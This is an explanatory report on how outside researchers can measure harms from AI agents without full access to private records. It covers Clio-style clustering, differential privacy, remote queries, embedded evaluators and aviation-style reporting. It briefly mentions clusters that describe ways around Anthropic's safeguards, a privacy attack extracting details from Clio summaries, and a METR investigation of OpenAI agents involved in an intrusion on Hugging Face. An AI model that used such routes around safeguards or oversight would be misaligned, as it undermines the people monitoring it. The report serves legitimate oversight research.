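To estimate an overall harm rate, researchers need either some of the hidden records or a well-supported limit on the harm rate in them. Rates for a particular sector are harder still to estimate, because the visible share, *s*, may be much smaller there. A researcher might see 60% of all AI use but nothing from defence ministries. For those ministries *s* is zero, so their harm rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, however good the evidence from banks is. A failure that occurs only in classified image analysis could be frequent there and never appear in her records.

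Correlated errors, where several systems fail on the same cases, are easy to miss even when every company publishes an accurate error rate. Suppose a million creditworthy people each apply to three banks, and each bank's agent wrongly refuses 2% of them. If the banks' errors are unrelated, about eight people are refused by all three. If the agents use the same model and make the same mistakes, 20,000 people are refused by all three.

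Each bank would report the same 2% in both cases. In the first, eight people have the very bad luck of being refused three times, but in the second, 20,000 people cannot get a loan anywhere for no good reason. To find out which is happening, a researcher would have to match applicants across the three banks' records. If the banks allowed it, she could also send the same invented applicants to all three agents. That might reveal a shared fault, but she would still need real applications to count the borrowers it had affected.

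## Trials of sharing records under restrictions

A researcher might be able to match applicants across three banks without getting copies of the banks' files. The banks could have software summarise the records, run her calculations themselves, or let a few trusted people read the files on the banks' premises. Organisations have tried versions of all three approaches, mostly with consumers' conversations or a developer's own test records.

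### Sorting conversations that nobody reads

The best-documented tool for summarising AI conversations is Anthropic's Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it turns conversations into short descriptions of what groups of people were doing:

1. A Claude model reads each conversation and answers a set question, such as what task the user wanted done, while leaving out private details.
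2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and sorts the answers into groups called clusters.
3. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts.
4. A model reads a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.
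6. Clio arranges the clusters from broad subjects to narrow ones for an analyst to browse.

Only cluster descriptions and counts leave the protected system, so an analyst might see the size of a cluster about letters to mortgage applicants but none of the letters. This requires users to trust Anthropic with their conversations and the analyst to trust the model's descriptions of them.

Anthropic tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 invented chats whose subjects it already knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a separate check of 5,000 real conversations, Anthropic found no private information in the final clusters. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a bank could afford to use a similar tool on its own records.

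Clio's definition of private information covers facts that could identify a small organisation, such as a business with 15 staff, but the 2024 study left out business customers. The 94% figure measures only how well Clio recognises a subject, not whether it would detect a misread payslip.

### Outside researchers ask their own questions

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a 2026 pilot in which outside researchers chose the questions. The participants were METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and research groups at Stanford and Oxford. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May through Clio, which Anthropic has renamed Anthropic Insights. The researchers received cluster descriptions and percentages but did not see any conversations.

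The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people gave Claude consequential tasks, which affect others or are hard to undo. People were most likely to do this when seeking professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves, so the finding shows that outside researchers can learn something surprising from summaries alone.

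According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the researchers could publish findings that were inconvenient for the company. Anthropic could review their work only for accuracy, users' privacy, its own confidential information, and information that would help people break its rules. It altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study because they described ways around its safeguards, and told the researchers why. It also withdrew the results of one Oxford question because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading clusters.

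Such mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, the public collection, where they could check the answers. But some questions that worked on WildChat's casual chats produced misleading categories when Anthropic applied them to Claude users' conversations.

The method has a more serious weakness for anyone studying harm. If a researcher asks Claude to criticise every conversation, it will find a fault, however small, in each one. Cluster titles can then exaggerate the fault, for example by labelling ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic therefore warns researchers not to use these clusters to measure how common a harm is.

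A small error rate can spoil such a measurement. Suppose 250 of 250,000 conversations are harmful, and the software finds all of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 2,500 harmless conversations, so about ten of every eleven flagged conversations would be false alarms. Someone could correct the figure by reading a random sample of the flagged conversations, but the pilot's privacy rules do not allow that.

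The pilot again excluded Anthropic's Team, Enterprise and API customers. Its privacy rules count it as a harm if a reader can link a recognisable company to a secret activity, such as an unannounced product. A bank would welcome that rule, but the pilot could not show how well it works on banks' records.

Anthropic asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the results before publication. They failed to identify any user in two weeks, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users in a cluster substantially, which will protect people better but make faults that affect only a few users more likely to disappear from the results.

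In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted private details from invented medical chats that they had processed with their own copy of Clio. They argue that the Imperial audit did not rule out this kind of attack, whereas Anthropic considers the attack possible but far too difficult for the likely reward. A bank would have to decide whether to rely on Anthropic's assessment or ask for a mathematical guarantee.

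### The price of a mathematical guarantee

Even harmless-looking percentages can reveal something about one person. In an example from Anthropic's appendix, a table lists 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations as showing low frustration and 29% as medium. The table omits the third category for privacy, but a reader can work out that the one remaining conversation showed high frustration.

Differential privacy prevents such deductions by adding random noise to the published answers. Let *D* and *D′* be two sets of loan files that are identical except that one contains a particular applicant's file. A method *M* is differentially private if, for every set of possible answers *S*,

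P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) is in *S*).

The same must hold with *D* and *D′* swapped. A small ε (epsilon) means the published answer would have been almost as likely without the applicant's file, so nobody can learn much about her from the answer.

Suppose a bank counts the files in which its agent made an error. Adding or removing one applicant's file changes the count by at most 1. If the bank chooses ε = 0.5, it can add noise to the count from a Laplace distribution (a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero) with a scale of 1/0.5 = 2. Any given noisy count is then at most about 1.65 times as likely with the applicant's file as without it, and the noise is between −6 and 6 about 95% of the time.

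| True number of errors | Published number, 95% of the time | Margin as a share of the true number |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 394 to 406 | 1.5% |
| 40 | 34 to 46 | 15% |
| 4 | −2 to 10 | 150% |

The noise hardly affects counts of common errors, but a researcher could not tell four serious accidents from none. Asking more questions increases the noise, because each answer reveals a little more about the records. To answer 20 questions with a total ε of 0.5, the bank would have to divide that total among the questions, and the margin on each answer would grow from 6 to about 120.

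This protects the applicant but does little for the bank, whose error rate is still visible. Hiding one bank's contribution requires a much wider margin of error. If 30 banks each supply 1,000 files, one bank could change the total number of errors by up to 1,000. The margin would then be about 6,000, which is too wide to be useful if the true total is 600.

The researcher could get a more useful answer by asking how many of the 30 banks have an error rate above 2%, since one bank can change that answer by only 1. If the true answer is 12, the published answer would usually be between 6 and 18. That range is imprecise, but it could show that the problem is not confined to one or two banks.

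Tamkin and colleagues found differential privacy difficult to apply to Clio because Clio produces written descriptions as well as numbers. Developers of other systems have tried to apply it, and Annamalai and colleagues name Urania as one system that offers a formal guarantee.

### Sending the question to the data

OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, has developed another approach. A researcher writes her analysis code using fake records with the same layout as the real ones, then sends it to the organisation that holds the data. Its staff inspect the code, run it on their own computers and decide whether to release the result.

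In pilots that OpenMined ran with the Christchurch Call, an international effort against terrorist content online, outside researchers studied recommendation systems at LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion without copying users' data. The pilots showed that companies could answer outsiders' questions about commercial systems, but mistakes in a conversation are harder to count than views and recommendations.

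OpenMined also worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on how to test a model when the tester wants to keep its questions secret and the developer wants to keep the model secret. They used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's operator can't look inside. The trial used public material in place of the secret model and questions, so it tested the mechanics without putting real secrets at risk.

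This approach suits the researcher who wants to know how many people all three banks refused. Software could match the banks' coded lists and return only the number, so no bank would see another's applicants. She would need further evidence to show that the refusals were wrong.

Help Net Security reports that eight members of a group of large financial companies spent months advising Anthropic on its system for detecting misuse. They wanted to know who would hold the data and the encryption keys, what data automated software could see, and when a person could look at it. If researchers submit their questions remotely, a bank can keep the data and the keys and approve every result.

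The researcher, in turn, has to trust the bank to run her code on all the relevant files. The bank could leave out every file with a complaint, and the answer would still look normal. She could guard against this by asking for the total number of files before sending her question and having an auditor confirm it.

### Why an employee usually cannot donate the records

Users can also give researchers their own conversations. Nicholas (2024), in *Grounding AI Policy*, recommends that AI companies build tools for this, such as a button for sharing a chat history. Researchers receive the actual conversations, so they can check what went wrong. Nicholas expects few privacy problems because users choose to share, but warns that people with the interest and technical skill to donate may not be typical.

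He limits his proposals to consumer products because business services raise trade-secret problems. A loan officer's chat history at work may contain the bank's lending rules and an applicant's payslips, which are not hers to share. Her employment contract probably forbids sharing them, and the bank's administrators may control whether she can export the history.

American trade-secret law protects employees who report a suspected crime in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but it does not extend that protection to employees who send records to a university for research.

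The bank could donate its own records if it removed the applicants' details or had another lawful basis for sharing them. An applicant could also donate her own records. European data-protection law entitles her to a copy of the personal data the bank holds about her, although the bank may be able to withhold its trade secrets. People whom the bank refused would have more reason to take part, so a study based on applicants' donations would overstate how often the agent refuses applicants.

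### What METR and Redwood could see at OpenAI

After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let outside investigators read raw records, on terms described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

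OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and provided a much larger set. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They estimated that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. Researchers who have only the files that banks choose to release cannot measure what is missing in this way.

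OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, none about whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The investigators could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too.

According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation needs the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews and a way to search the training data. At OpenAI, the team had most of the transcripts and some interviews.

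OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the investigation. It allowed 30 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had more than 100. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. That statement is useful, but readers cannot verify it.

METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on an OpenAI model to analyse it and found that the model made mistakes. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. An investigator with a legal right to return would not have had that worry, though METR stands by its conclusions.

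OpenAI could share these records without asking a bank for permission because they came from its own tests. The investigation is good evidence that outsiders can study raw agent records quickly, but OpenAI's customers had little reason to object to the sharing.

### What embedded evaluators may see

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports the employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September. It argues that testing a finished model is too late, because some dangers arise during development or when a company uses a model internally. Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator itself, but its argument is sound. The argument mostly concerns the developer's own conduct rather than what happens at a bank.

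In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or is commercially sensitive. METR is to examine such material and publish its conclusions.

The published accounts differ on how Anthropic restricts customer data. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' design are off limits. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relies on TechCrunch, says that Anthropic may remove the same three categories of information from METR's publications.

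If the UA.News account is right, METR might be able to read some business conversations and check whether Anthropic's software classified them correctly, but it could not if the Reuters account is right. Either way, Anthropic could keep the bank's records out of anything METR published.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators with less access have fewer rights. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs permission to publish. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outsiders published, though one of its sources said Anthropic had since become more flexible.

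Accenture's independence may also be a problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic is paying Accenture for the evaluation and already runs a joint business group with the firm. Even if Accenture does careful work, it could be reluctant to upset a partner.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Even full access would not override OpenAI's confidentiality promises to its customers.

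### The security objection

A company that trusts an evaluator's motives may still worry about the evaluator's computer security. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) identifies seven kinds of security risk, based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Some are risks to the model, such as theft or tampering by outsiders. Others, such as accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after the work has ended, would be equally dangerous for a bank's records.

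The matrix compares these risks across six types of access, from sending a model questions to examining its internal workings. An evaluator should therefore get only the access a particular question requires, and only for as long as necessary. Someone checking 200 loan files, for example, does not need permanent access to the whole archive.

RUSI published the framework with Google's support. It covers private evaluators of closed models rather than government regulators. Its severity ratings are expert judgements, so a bank can use them to help choose precautions but not to estimate how likely a leak is.

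### What aviation did about frightened witnesses

For half a century, aviation has dealt with people who know about a danger but fear the consequences of reporting it. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's crew.

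The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes identifying details before adding a report to a public database. Someone who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, although the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

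The scheme makes reporting less risky for the pilot because NASA has no power to punish, and the protection from penalties gives the pilot a reason to report. The earlier model of the banks predicted that none would disclose if disclosure had a downside and no reward.

It could also help the loan officer who cannot donate her chat history. She could describe how the agent misread a particular kind of payslip without attaching the payslip or naming the bank. Researchers could then try to reproduce the fault with invented documents. She would also need legal protection against her employer, because a regulator's promise would not stop the bank from dismissing her.

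NASA has received well over a million reports and has used them to issue safety warnings. The FAA says the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It credits new aircraft, regulations and joint safety work by government and industry, so the effect of confidential reporting on this risk is unknown. Because the reports are voluntary, they also cannot be used to measure how often a mistake happens.

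### Commercial and national objections

A bank mainly wants to protect its lending methods and its customers, and to avoid handing evidence to people who might sue. A defence ministry may need to hide that it uses AI for a particular task at all. A precaution that satisfies one can therefore be useless to the other.

| Method | Commercial objections | National objections |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Mostly met if each cluster covers many companies | A cluster's title could reveal a secret activity |
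| Differential privacy | Protects customers well; hiding a company's contribution costs much more accuracy | A noisy total can still reveal what a ministry does |
| Remote questions | Mostly met, because the bank approves the code and the result | Possible with cleared staff, if the answer itself is safe to release |
| Donation by employees | Not met | Not met |
| Supervised reading | Partly met by confidentiality agreements and limited access | Possible with cleared readers, who could publish little |
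| Confidential incident reports | Mostly met if the report omits customers' details and business methods | Possible inside government, with general warnings for outsiders |

Letting researchers submit questions remotely looks the most promising option for a bank, because the bank keeps its files and the researcher still chooses what to ask. Publishing a named bank's error rate could still lead to a lawsuit. Pooling answers from many banks would reduce that risk, and a few people could read records under supervision to check whether the software had recognised errors correctly.

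Hiding individual records is rarely enough to protect a defence ministry's secrets. If a ministry published a count of the errors its AI agent made while examining satellite images of ports, even with random noise added, a rival would learn that the ministry uses AI to watch ports. A general description of the fault, like the earlier one about confusing large vehicles, would be safer, but outsiders could not check it.

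Secure enclaves could let two governments test a model without exchanging the model or the test questions. For example, British testers could examine an American model without it leaving the United States. The US government would still have to permit the test, and in September it reportedly wanted British testers to wait.
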